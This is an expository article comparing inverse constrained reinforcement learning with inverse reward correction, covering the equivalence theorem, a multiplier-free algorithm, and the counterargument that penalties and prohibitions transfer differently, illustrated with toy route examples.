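# Whether inverse constrained reinforcement learning reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

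## Learning rewards and learning constraints from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write that reward, which is hard to do well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses recordings of an expert who already behaves well to infer a reward under which that behaviour would be the best available. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the expert's reward as known and infers only what the expert was avoiding.

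The case for learning only the constraints is that a task's main aim is easier to write down than its constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes most rewards as doing one thing while not doing various other things. A driver's main aim, to arrive soon, fits in one line, but the unwritten rules that a careful driver also follows do not. It therefore makes sense to write the aim by hand and learn the rules from examples.

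Researchers disagree about whether inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a separate problem from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that ICRL is IRL with a superfluous layer of optimisation. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replies that the simpler method does learn from fewer samples, but that what it learns can become unsafe in a new environment.

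### Decision problems, costs and budgets

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t. For any function f of states and actions, the expected discounted total under policy π is

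$$J(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With f = r this is the expected return, which ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. The same notation works for a cost.

It is often easier to think about where a policy goes than about the policy itself. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

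Over an unlimited horizon, J(π, f) is the sum of ρ(s, a) f(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. So J is linear in f, and J(π, r − λc) equals J(π, r) − λJ(π, c) for any number λ. Much of the dispute depends on this identity. The formula for J also implies that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same total under every reward and every cost.

In a toy problem, an agent can take three routes from a start to a goal. A shortcut through a cell X gives a total reward of 10, a detour gives 9, and a third route gives 5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the first two routes; the third is an addition to its example. The expert always takes the detour. An agent that only maximised the reward would take the shortcut, so the reward alone does not explain the expert's choice.

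A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a), usually non-negative, and a budget δ, the highest expected total cost allowed. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\delta.$$

If the budget is zero and costs are non-negative, the constraint is hard, meaning the agent may never take a costly action in any state it can reach. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which tolerates some cost on average. Liu and colleagues note that a soft constraint even permits visits to extremely costly states if the chance of reaching them is small enough. Suppose passing through X costs 1. With a budget of zero, the best policy always takes the detour and earns 9. With a budget of 0.2, the best policy takes the shortcut on one trip in five and earns 9.2 on average.

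### The multiplier

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it into a series of unconstrained ones. The Lagrangian attaches a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, to the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,r)-\lambda\big(J(\pi,c)-\delta\big)\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,r-\lambda c)+\lambda\delta.$$

For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Yue and colleagues cite a known result that the Lagrangian problem and the original one have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

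Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the algorithm has to find it during training. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that trains a policy on r − λc in each round, measures the policy's cost J(π, c), and adds η(J(π, c) − δ) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, λ becomes zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the policy's cost is above δ and falls while it is below.

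In the toy problem with a budget of zero and η = 0.3, the agent takes the shortcut at λ = 0 and incurs a cost of 1, so λ rises to 0.3, then 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. At 1.2 the shortcut is worth only 8.8, and the agent switches to the detour. Its cost is now zero, which equals the budget, so λ stays at 1.2.

With a budget of 0.2, the multiplier rises by 0.24 in each round on the shortcut and falls by 0.06 in each round on the detour, so it ends up oscillating around 1, with four rounds of detour for every round of shortcut. Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. After many rounds, this mixture takes the shortcut about a fifth of the time, which is optimal.

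### Two players, then three levels

IRL has a neat statement as a game between two optimisers with opposite aims. One chooses a reward f from some class F, looking for a reward under which the expert outscores the learner. The other chooses the learner's policy so as to close the gap:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in F}\; J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

where π_E is the expert's policy. In practice an outer loop adjusts f and an inner loop retrains the policy on it. Suppose the learner in the toy problem begins on the shortcut. A reward of 1 for the detour and 0 for everything else puts the expert ahead by 1. The learner retrains, moves to the detour, and after that no reward function can separate the two.

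The policy IRL recovers is right, but the reward it infers is only one of many that would make that policy optimal. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. IRL algorithms therefore need another principle to choose among the candidate rewards.

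ICRL keeps the outer loop and replaces the inner one with a constrained problem. Kim and colleagues begin with a policy that should earn as much as possible under the known reward r, while no cost function in a class C may show it to be costlier than the expert:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in C}\; J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\le 0.$$

The budget here is the expert's own cost, not a number that somebody sets by hand. Attaching a multiplier to the constraint, moving the minimisation inside, and using the linearity of J gives the three-level game that both sides of the dispute take as their starting point:

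$$\max_{c\in C}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

The innermost level trains a policy on r − λc. The middle level raises λ for as long as the learner's cost exceeds the expert's. The outermost level changes the cost function to assign cost to whatever the learner does more often than the expert. In the toy problem, the learner first takes the shortcut, so the outer level puts a cost on X. The middle level then raises λ until the shortcut is no longer worth taking, and the learner takes the detour, as the expert does.

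The policy depends on λ and c only through their product, λc. At the innermost level, a cost of 1 at X with λ = 1.2 is therefore equivalent to a cost of 0.5 at X with λ = 2.4. The argument that one of the three levels can be removed starts from this redundancy.

### Where the method came from

Scobee and Sastry posed the problem for small, discrete environments. They argued that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than one elaborate reward. Their method builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which models the expert as noisily optimal, with the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. (Later algorithms use the same idea in the form of entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness in the policy that makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action some probability.) If the reward is fixed, the constraint that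 makes the demonstrations most likely is the one that rules out the trajectories with the most total probability under the model, without ruling out anything the expert did.

In the toy problem, the unconstrained model assigns probabilities of about 73% to the shortcut, 27% to the detour and 0.5% to the third route. Banning X rules out the shortcut and raises the detour to 98%. Also banning the third route would raise it to 100%. That second ban is consistent with the data, and a method free to keep adding constraints would always end up forbidding everything the expert did not do. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, choosing whichever rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.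 Banning X reduces the divergence from about 1.32 to 0.02. Banning the third route could reduce it by only about 0.02 more, below the threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments, so the algorithm would stop and leave that route open.

The method was tested on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. On the grid, it recovered most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on one diagonal move that no sensible agent would have made, which is expected because demonstrations carry almost no information about a ban that would not change the agent's behavior. From the recordings, it inferred the obstacle and three constraints that did not exist.

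Anwar and colleagues named ICRL and extended it to continuous, high-dimensional problems, where listing candidate constraints one by one is impractical. In their example, the lower of two bridges has a lion on it in the real world but not in the simulator. An agent that sees the expert take the longer route can infer that the lower bridge should be avoided, without learning why. They train a neural network ζ(s, a), with outputs between 0 and 1, to estimate whether an action is permitted, and use 1 − ζ as the cost. The inner loop solves the constrained problem with a Lagrangian, as above. They wanted hard constraints, but because the network never outputs exactly 1, no policy would satisfy a budget of zero, so they used a very small positive budget.

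Because of the choice of network output, the cost can never exceed 1. In the toy problem, subtracting it from the reward without a multiplier could never make the shortcut worth less than the detour. This design therefore needs λ to set the size of the penalty, while the network determines where the penalty applies.

Later work relaxed the restriction to hard constraints. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) learns constraints that the expert satisfies only on average over an episode. Control theorists have developed a related approach, constrained inverse optimal control, which looks for constraints under which the demonstrations satisfy the equations any constrained optimum must obey. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe the tradeoff between this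 approach and ICRL. The control methods need little data but usually require known, smooth dynamics and a constraint of known form. ICRL can usually work with a simulator and a flexible network, but it needs a great deal of exploration, some of which may itself be unsafe. A known reward remains the default assumption, including in Zhang and colleagues' main problem.

### Three procedures

The word "IRL" covers two different things in this literature, and the dispute is hard to follow unless they are kept apart.

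Full IRL learns the whole reward without using the known one. Reward correction keeps the known reward r and learns a term Δr to add to it. Yue and colleagues call this inverse reward correction and count a correction as valid exactly when the expert's policy is optimal for r + Δr. Similarly, they count a cost function as a valid solution to ICRL exactly when the expert's policy is optimal in the constrained problem with that cost. The method that Hugessen and colleagues call IRL is reward correction, because it trains the policy on the known reward minus a learned cost.

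| | Full IRL | Reward correction | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the known reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns | A complete reward f | An added term Δr | A cost c, with a multiplier λ |
| Inner loop | Ordinary learning on f | Ordinary learning on r + Δr | Constrained learning on r and c |
| A valid answer in the toy problem | 1 for the detour, 0 for the rest | −1.2 at X | X is forbidden |

Unlike the other methods, full IRL doesn't preserve the fact that the shortcut was worth 10 and the detour 9. The reward in its column reproduces the expert's behavior, but there is no obvious way to combine it with a new task. Yue and colleagues set full IRL aside for roughly this reason, and the comparison that matters is between reward correction and ICRL.

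A ban on X and a penalty for entering it can each fully explain the expert's behavior. If X is banned, the agent has to choose between 9 and 5, so it takes the detour. If entering X carries a penalty p, the shortcut is worth 10 − p, which is below 9 whenever p is greater than 1. (At exactly 1 the two routes tie, so the expert's choice is optimal but no longer the only optimal one.) A penalty of 1.01, a penalty of 100 and a ban all fit the demonstrations equally well. Watching the expert for longer would not distinguish them, since the expert would take the detour in every case.

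Asking whether ICRL reduces to reward correction is therefore asking at least three things:

1. Do the two optimisation problems have the same optimum? This is a question for proof. It asks for which classes of cost functions the three-level game has the same value and the same solutions as the two-level game in which λc has become a single learned term.
2. Do they perform equally well on the task where the expert was recorded? Equal optima do not guarantee this, because real algorithms have limited data and neural networks that stop short of the optimum, and an extra level of optimisation might make training either steadier or harder.
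3. Do they lead to the same behaviour after transfer? Here one takes the cost or the correction learned in a source environment, moves it to a target environment with a different reward or different dynamics, trains a new policy, and checks whether that policy is still safe and still earns a good return.

Hugessen and colleagues prove an equivalence theorem for a broad class of cost functions and report experiments in which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does as well or better. They also write that there is "no loss in the transferability of the constraint". Yue and colleagues accept that the problem can be rewritten with two levels whenever the correction term can represent the optimal λc. They dispute the claim about transfer, because a fixed penalty and a prohibition can produce different behavior in a new setting.

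## The case that learning a constraint is learning a reward

The central idea of Hugessen and colleagues is that an algorithm that learns its cost function does not need a separate multiplier to convert cost into units of reward. When the cost function is given, the algorithm has to search for a multiplier λ that keeps the policy within its budget. If cost is the number of broken plates, for example, λ sets how much reward each broken plate outweighs. In the inverse problem, the algorithm has to construct the cost function from demonstrations, so it can construct one that is already in units of reward.

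Only the product λc affects the policy, so in the toy problem a cost of 1.5 at X with a multiplier of 1 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.5. The last column below shows how much worse the expert's detour is than the best route.

| Cost at X | Multiplier λ | Shortcut | Detour | Third route | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
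| 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The budget does not prevent the reduction to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the game that Kim and colleagues derive, the budget's term in the Lagrangian is λJ(π_E, c). This equals J(π_E, λc), so λ still appears only as a multiple of c.

### Removing the multiplier

The theorem is easiest to follow in terms of the expert's shortfall. For any cost function c, let

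$$G(c)=\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

The learner can always copy the expert, so G(c) is never above zero. It equals zero if no policy outscores the expert under the corrected reward r − c. Otherwise, it is minus the amount by which the best policy outscores the expert. In the toy problem with a penalty p at X, G is p − 1 for p below 1 and 0 for p of 1 or more. The three-level game maximises G(λc) over c and λ, while the two-level game drops λ and maximises G(c) over c.

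Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues has two parts. Part one requires the class C of cost functions to be a convex cone, which means that adding two members, or multiplying a member by a non-negative number, always gives another member. All non-negative functions of states and actions form a convex cone. Functions with values between 0 and 1 do not, since doubling a cost of 0.8 gives 1.6. If C is a convex cone, the two games have the same value:

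$$\max_{c\in C}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; G(\lambda c)\;=\;\max_{c\in C}\; G(c).$$

The proof takes one step in each direction:

1. The left side is at least as large as the right. Whatever c the two-level game chooses, the three-level game can choose the same c and set λ to 1, which gives G(c). Having other multipliers to choose from cannot make the maximum smaller.
2. The right side is at least as large as the left. Take any c and any λ that the three-level game might choose. Because C is a cone, the function c′ = λc also belongs to C. The two-level game can choose c′ directly, and G(c′) = G(λc). This works for every c and λ, so it works for the best pair.

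The argument holds for random transitions, any reward, and neural network policies. It also holds with an entropy bonus, because the bonus involves neither c nor λ. The proof requires only that multiples of a cost stay in the class, and does not use convexity. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post that applies the method to a small robot car, accordingly states the condition as closure under multiplication by positive numbers.

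The same steps also show that removing the multiplier neither loses a solution of the game nor creates a spurious one. If c and λ are optimal in the three-level game, then λc is optimal in the two-level game. Conversely, if c is optimal in the two-level game, then c with a multiplier of 1 is optimal in the three-level game.

### Changing the order of play

The two-level game differs from IRL as usually stated in the order of moves. In the IRL game, the learner commits to a policy, and its opponent then picks the reward under which the expert outperforms that policy by the most. In the two-level game, one player picks the cost first, and the other then picks a policy in response. Moving second can be an advantage, so the two games could in principle have different values.

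Suppose an expert goes left half the time and right half the time, while the learner has to go the same way every time. An opponent can set the reward for going left to any w between −1 and 1, and going right always earns 0. If the learner commits first to going left, the opponent sets w to −1, so the expert averages −0.5 and the learner gets −1, a gap of 0.5. If the learner commits first to going right, the opponent sets w to 1, and the gap is again 0.5. But if the opponent commits first, the learner takes the better side and does at least as well as the expert, so the opponent can do no better than a gap of 0. The order stops mattering once the learner can randomise, because going left half the time gives a gap of 0 whatever w is.

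Sion's minimax theorem generalizes this. In the form needed here, it states that the order of play does not affect the value if both players choose from convex sets, at least one of those sets is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of vectors), and the payoff is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

Part two of Theorem 4.1 sets up the problem so that these conditions hold. It assumes that rewards and costs come from the same class F, and that every function in F is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the state and action, with any weights. It also assumes a compact policy class. The proof then goes as follows:

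1. Replace each policy π with a vector ψ that lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Because every function in F is linear in the features, J(π, f) is the inner product ⟨ψ, w_f⟩, where w_f holds the weights of f. Nothing else about the policy affects its score.
2. Write the gap between expert and learner as ⟨ψ_E − ψ, w_r − w_c⟩. For a fixed cost this is linear in ψ, and for a fixed policy it is linear in w_c, apart from a constant.
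3. Show that the set Ψ of vectors that some policy can achieve is convex and compact. Hugessen and colleagues take this from earlier work on the geometry of value functions.
4. Apply Sion's theorem to exchange the two players:

$$\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;\sup_{w_c}\;\langle\psi_E-\psi,\,w_r-w_c\rangle\;=\;\sup_{w_c}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;\langle\psi_E-\psi,\,w_r-w_c\rangle.$$

The left side is an IRL game and the right side is the two-level game. A vector space contains every multiple of its members, so part one applies and the three-level game has the same value. By the theorem, any solution of IRL over the shifted class F − r solves the ICRL problem. This class contains the functions c − r, which are the corrected rewards r − c with the sign reversed. IRL over this class is therefore reward correction, since it keeps the known reward r fixed and learns only c.

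Part two needs much stronger assumptions than part one. For instance, its weights can be negative, so some of its "costs" are bonuses. Hugessen and colleagues also acknowledge that a convex cone is not compact, which rules out the performance guarantees that Kim and colleagues prove for their algorithm, but they respond that those guarantees often don't apply anyway when a deep network is trained to represent the constraint.

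### The penalty already in the likelihood

There is a second argument for the reduction that does not need the game at all. It comes from the likelihood that Anwar and colleagues used when they introduced ICRL. With ζ(s, a) again their network's estimate of whether an action is permitted, they model the probability of an expert trajectory τ as

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,r(\tau)\big)\prod_{t}\zeta(s_t,a_t)\;=\;\exp\Big(\beta\,r(\tau)+\sum_t\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

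where r(τ) is the total reward and β measures how reliably the expert picks better trajectories over worse ones. The expression on the right contains no constraint. Leaving discounting aside, it describes an unconstrained, noisily optimal agent with the reward r + (1/β) log ζ. Since ζ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and the added term is a penalty.

Liu and colleagues write the model as exp(r + β log φ), where φ is their symbol for ζ and β weights the penalty instead of the reward. The two versions are identical when β is 1. They derive theirs from a log barrier, a standard optimisation device that replaces a hard boundary with a penalty that grows without limit as the boundary gets closer.

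In the toy problem with β = 1, setting ζ to 0.1 at X imposes a penalty of 2.3, which reduces the shortcut's value to 7.7 and its probability from 73% to 21%. At ζ = 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 and the probability is under 3%. As ζ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and the probability approaches zero, so in this model a ban is the limiting case of a penalty. Although ζ stays between 0 and 1, the penalty −log ζ can take any positive value, and the class of all such penalties is closed under scaling, as part one requires.

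The outer loop of Anwar and colleagues' method has the same form as maximum-entropy IRL. To improve ζ, they average the gradient of log ζ over the expert's trajectories and subtract its average over the learner's. Maximum-entropy IRL updates a learned reward f the same way, with f in place of log ζ. The constraint enters only in the inner loop, where they train the policy with a Lagrangian on the cost 1 − ζ to sample trajectories from the model.

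That step is avoidable, and a lemma in their own appendix explains why. It states that the policy with the highest expected reward plus 1/β times its entropy produces trajectories with probability proportional to exp(βr(τ)). If the reward is r + (1/β) log ζ, this is exactly the distribution in the likelihood above, so ordinary entropy-regularised learning would produce the required samples without a multiplier. (The likelihood holds only for deterministic environments, so this argument does too. Part one of the theorem has no such restriction.)

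Anwar and colleagues tested something close to this. One of their baselines trains a policy on r + log ζ, with ζ taken from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The baseline matched their full method on the original tasks but did badly when they reused its ζ for other agents.

### The simplified algorithm

The theorem concerns optimal solutions, and an algorithm still has to find them. Hugessen and colleagues present this as a practical question. An explicit multiplier might make the optimisation smoother or rougher, and earlier Lagrangian methods might have done well because of other components that happened to come with them. Their algorithm therefore keeps some of those components and drops the multiplier. It repeats the following steps:

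1. The current policy acts in a simulator that provides the known reward but does not enforce the constraint. The algorithm stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and uses the current cost network to compute a cost for each one.
3. It updates two critics, which are networks that estimate the future total that follows from taking a given action in a given state. One critic estimates future reward and the other estimates future cost.
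4. It updates the policy to favour actions with a high estimated reward minus estimated cost.
5. After many rounds of these four steps, it updates the cost network, lowering the cost of what the expert does and raising the cost of what the current policy does.

For every 5,000 simulator steps in the experiments, the cost network takes one gradient step and the policy takes 5,000. The policy learner is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. The simplest version of the method has a single critic for r − c, which makes it the same as any adversarial IRL algorithm with the known reward r added to the learned term −c.

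**The output of the cost network.** Anwar and colleagues' network ends in a sigmoid, the function that keeps its output between 0 and 1. Because such a cost needs a multiplier to set its size, the new network needs an output that can grow. It should also stay positive. Hugessen and colleagues want the learned term only to discourage behaviour, never to reward it, because such a term is easier to interpret as a constraint and to reuse as one. (They argue that it can be reused with a new multiplier at no loss, which Yue and colleagues dispute.)

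Their first version clips the output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards by their running mean and variance. The cap violates the cone condition, but the rescaling should keep the required penalties below the cap. A more serious problem is that the clipped output is constant outside this range. If the network initially outputs −3 at X, the cost there is 0, and a small change to the weights leaves it at 0, so the gradient at X is zero even if the cost should rise.

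The second version uses a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. With a constant of 0.01, an output of −3 becomes −0.03, and the gradient is small but not zero. Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by a positive number k multiplies the cost by k everywhere. The networks of a given shape are therefore closed under scaling, which is the only condition for part one of the theorem.

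**The penalty on the expert's cost.** A leaky output can still go below zero, and nothing caps it from above. Hugessen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's data, with a weight of 0.1, so that the cost network minimises

$$J(\pi_E,c)-J(\pi,c)+0.1\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[c(s,a)^2\big].$$

(The signs of the first two terms here follow the paper's pseudocode and raise the cost of the learner's own behaviour. The formula printed in the paper has them reversed.) The penalty is included because the expert's behaviour is assumed to be safe, so its cost should be zero.

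The toy problem shows this effect if the detour's cost x and the shortcut's cost y are free numbers that start at 0, with a step size of 0.6. The learner begins on the shortcut. Without the squared penalty, the first update sets y to 0.6 and x to −0.6. The shortcut is now worth 9.4 and the detour 9.6, so the learner switches to the detour. It now behaves identically to the expert, so the first two terms cancel and learning stops. The policy is right, but the learned term is partly a penalty on the shortcut and partly a bonus for the detour.

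With the squared penalty, the first update is the same, but x then shrinks towards zero. After four rounds the detour is worth less than 9.4 and the learner returns to the shortcut. The next update raises y to 1.2 and lowers x to about −0.9, and the learner switches back to the detour. This time x can shrink to zero without changing the policy, because the detour is then worth 9 and the shortcut only 8.8. The algorithm ends with a cost of 1.2 at X and none on the expert's route.

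Anwar and colleagues also use a regulariser, but theirs discourages costs on both the learner's and the expert's trajectories, to keep the number of constraints small. Hugessen and colleagues apply theirs only to the expert's data, so the cost can grow as large as needed wherever the expert does not go.

For a fixed policy, the future total of r − c is the future total of the reward r minus the future total of the cost c, so one critic or two should in principle give the same answer. In practice, the reward stays the same throughout training and the cost keeps changing. A single critic has to keep relearning the combined total, while a separate reward critic can build on what it has already learned. Lagrangian methods usually have two critics, and Hugessen and colleagues suspected that this could account for some of these methods' apparent advantage over IRL. They also found it helpful to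 train the policy without the cost critic for the first 500,000 of 5 million steps.

Networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that this can happen even in classifying handwritten digits, if the training task changes in a suitable way, and that making the network larger reduces the problem without eliminating it. Constraint inference seems especially prone to it, because the true reward is available from the first step, before the cost network has learned anything, so the early policy may settle on the unconstrained behaviour. Hugessen and colleagues therefore reset the last layer of the network periodically. When they combine this with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic, because the cost it estimates keeps changing.

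Not all of these components are essential. The robot car in *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* uses the leaky output and the squared penalty, but not the separate critics or the resets. The known reward is for speed, so the learned term has to supply the rule about staying in the right-hand lane. The expert is a hand-written controller that uses exact coordinates from the simulator to steer towards a point ahead on the centre line of the lane. On the larger of two simulated tracks, the resulting policy spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a policy trained on speed alone.

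### What the simplification offers

The most direct benefit is removing one nested loop. In the three-level method, every change to the cost function starts a new search for λ, and each λ tried requires more policy training. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.3, the agent had to train at five values of λ before it stopped taking the shortcut, all for one fixed cost function. The two-level method finds the right size for the penalty in the same updates that determine where the penalty applies.

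Fewer levels should also mean less tuning. A multiplier needs a starting value and a learning rate, and Anwar and colleagues set these to 1.0 and 0.1 for one simulated robot and to 0.1 and 1.0 for another. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate of the cost network, choosing between two values for each environment. Their method has extra settings, such as the weight on the squared penalty, but they did not tune these for each environment.

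They also tried to build a Lagrangian version on soft actor-critic, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently across five environments. I would not put much weight on that failure alone, since Kim and colleagues got a similar algorithm to work. However, their algorithm needed additional components, including alternating the learning with direct imitation of the expert, which somewhat supports the view that the three-level problem is hard to train.

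The third benefit is access to the much larger literature on IRL. If constraint inference is IRL with a known term in the reward, improvements to IRL should carry over with little extra work. Hugessen and colleagues are most interested in offline methods, which learn only from existing recordings. These methods would matter in applications such as power networks, where experimenting with an unsafe controller is unacceptable.

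Removing the multiplier is not enough to make the method work offline. The cost update compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's, and without a simulator the data on the learner's behaviour must come from another source. Hugessen and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their own algorithm explores online, and in October 2026 Zhang and colleagues still cited it as an example of a method that needs online exploration. They name ICSDICE (2024) as the main earlier offline method for ICRL. It relies on a second fixed dataset from policies that may have violated the constraint, and such data can be dangerous to collect. Zhang and colleagues instead learn a model of the dynamics from the expert's data and use it to generate hypothetical trajectories, close to the demonstrations, that would have earned more reward. The expert did not take them, which is evidence that something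 ruled them out.

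## The case that a constraint differs from a reward correction

Researchers who distinguish constraints from reward corrections mostly accept that a penalty can reproduce the expert's behaviour as well as a prohibition can. They object that many different penalties fit the same demonstrations, and that most of these penalties are a poor guide to what the expert was avoiding.

### Simpler descriptions

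Scobee and Sastry separate rewards from constraints because the two together are often easier to write down than a single reward. In one of their examples, a general model of driving includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s². They represent both limits by deleting the states and actions that exceed them, and leave the reward, such as minimising travel time, unchanged. They also delete any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeat this until no such actions remain. To combine two constraints, they delete everything that either one rules out.

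If the speed limit is a penalty instead, someone has to choose its size. The penalty must outweigh the benefit of speeding, which depends on the length of the trip and how much an early arrival is worth. A penalty that keeps a commuter below 100 km/h might not be enough for someone about to miss a flight. A prohibition doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty size. Scobee and Sastry consider a hard constraint more natural for requirements like not hitting pedestrians.

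However, a penalty can also be described briefly. "Subtract a million above 100 km/h" is almost as short as a ban on exceeding that speed, and it has the same effect on any ordinary trip. Scobee and Sastry's descriptions are short mainly because their algorithm adds only a few constraints and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. A method that learns reward corrections could also make only a few changes, though a valid correction doesn't have to be simple.

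### Actions that pay more than the expert's

Yue and colleagues make this point precise by comparing the set of all valid corrections with the set of all valid costs. The result of comparing one learned correction with one learned cost would depend on how each algorithm selects from its valid answers.

The comparison uses the advantage function, which measures how much better or worse an action is than a policy's usual behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π itself takes in s. The advantage is the difference:

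$$A^{r,\pi}(s,a)=Q^{r,\pi}(s,a)-V^{r,\pi}(s).$$

In the toy problem, one can treat the choice of route as a single action. The expert always takes the detour, so V is 9 and the advantage is +1 for the shortcut, 0 for the detour and −4 for the third route.

If an action the expert avoided has a positive advantage, the expert passed up reward. An expert who cared only about reward would never do that, so something else must have ruled the action out. Kim and colleagues rely on the same inference when they learn constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour. Avoiding an action with a negative advantage needs no such explanation, because the expert had no reason to take it.

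The same calculation works when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. Yue and colleagues use a small grid with a discount factor of 0.7 and a reward of 10 at the goal. From one cell, the agent can reach the goal in three moves by stepping up through a forbidden cell, or in five by stepping right and going around it. The reward is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 by the short path and 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4 by the long one. The expert takes the long path, so stepping up has an advantage of about +2.5. Stepping down has an advantage of about −1.2 and walking into the wall on the left about −0.7, since both only delay reaching the goal.

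### Two sets of valid answers

Lemma 4.1 of Yue and colleagues describes the valid corrections. A correction Δr is valid exactly when, under the reward r + Δr, every action that the expert takes has the same value as the expert's policy, and no other action has a higher one:

$$Q^{r+\Delta r,\pi_E}(s,a)\;\begin{cases}=V^{r+\Delta r,\pi_E}(s) & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] \le V^{r+\Delta r,\pi_E}(s) & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s)=0.\end{cases}$$

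This is the standard condition for the expert's policy to be optimal, and it is the only condition. In the toy problem, suppose the correction on the expert's route is zero. The shortcut and the third route must then each be worth at most 9 after correction, so the shortcut's correction must be −1 or lower, and the third route's can be anything up to +4. A valid correction can therefore give the third route a bonus of 3 or a penalty of 1,000, although the expert's behaviour is not evidence for either.

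Lemma 4.3 describes the valid costs. It comes from Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and it sorts actions by their advantage under the known reward:

- If the expert takes the action, the expected total cost after it must equal the expert's own expected total cost.
- If the expert does not take the action and its advantage is positive, the expected total cost after it must be higher than the expert's.
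- If the expert does not take the action and its advantage is zero or negative, the expected total cost after it must be no higher than the expert's.

With a hard constraint and non-negative costs, the expert's total cost is zero. The cost in the toy problem must therefore be positive on the shortcut and zero on the detour and the third route. On the grid, it must be positive for stepping up and zero for stepping down or left.

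The table below compares five candidates for the toy problem. Each row lists the amount a candidate assigns to each route. Used as a reward correction, a candidate subtracts these amounts from the reward, so a negative amount is a bonus. Used as a hard cost, it forbids every route with a positive amount.

| Shortcut | Detour | Third route | Valid correction? | Valid hard cost under Lemma 4.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
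| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No, the shortcut is still worth 9.5 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0 | 3 | Yes | No, it forbids the third route |
| 1.2 | 0 | −3 | Yes | No, costs cannot be negative |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | Yes | No, it forbids the expert's own route |

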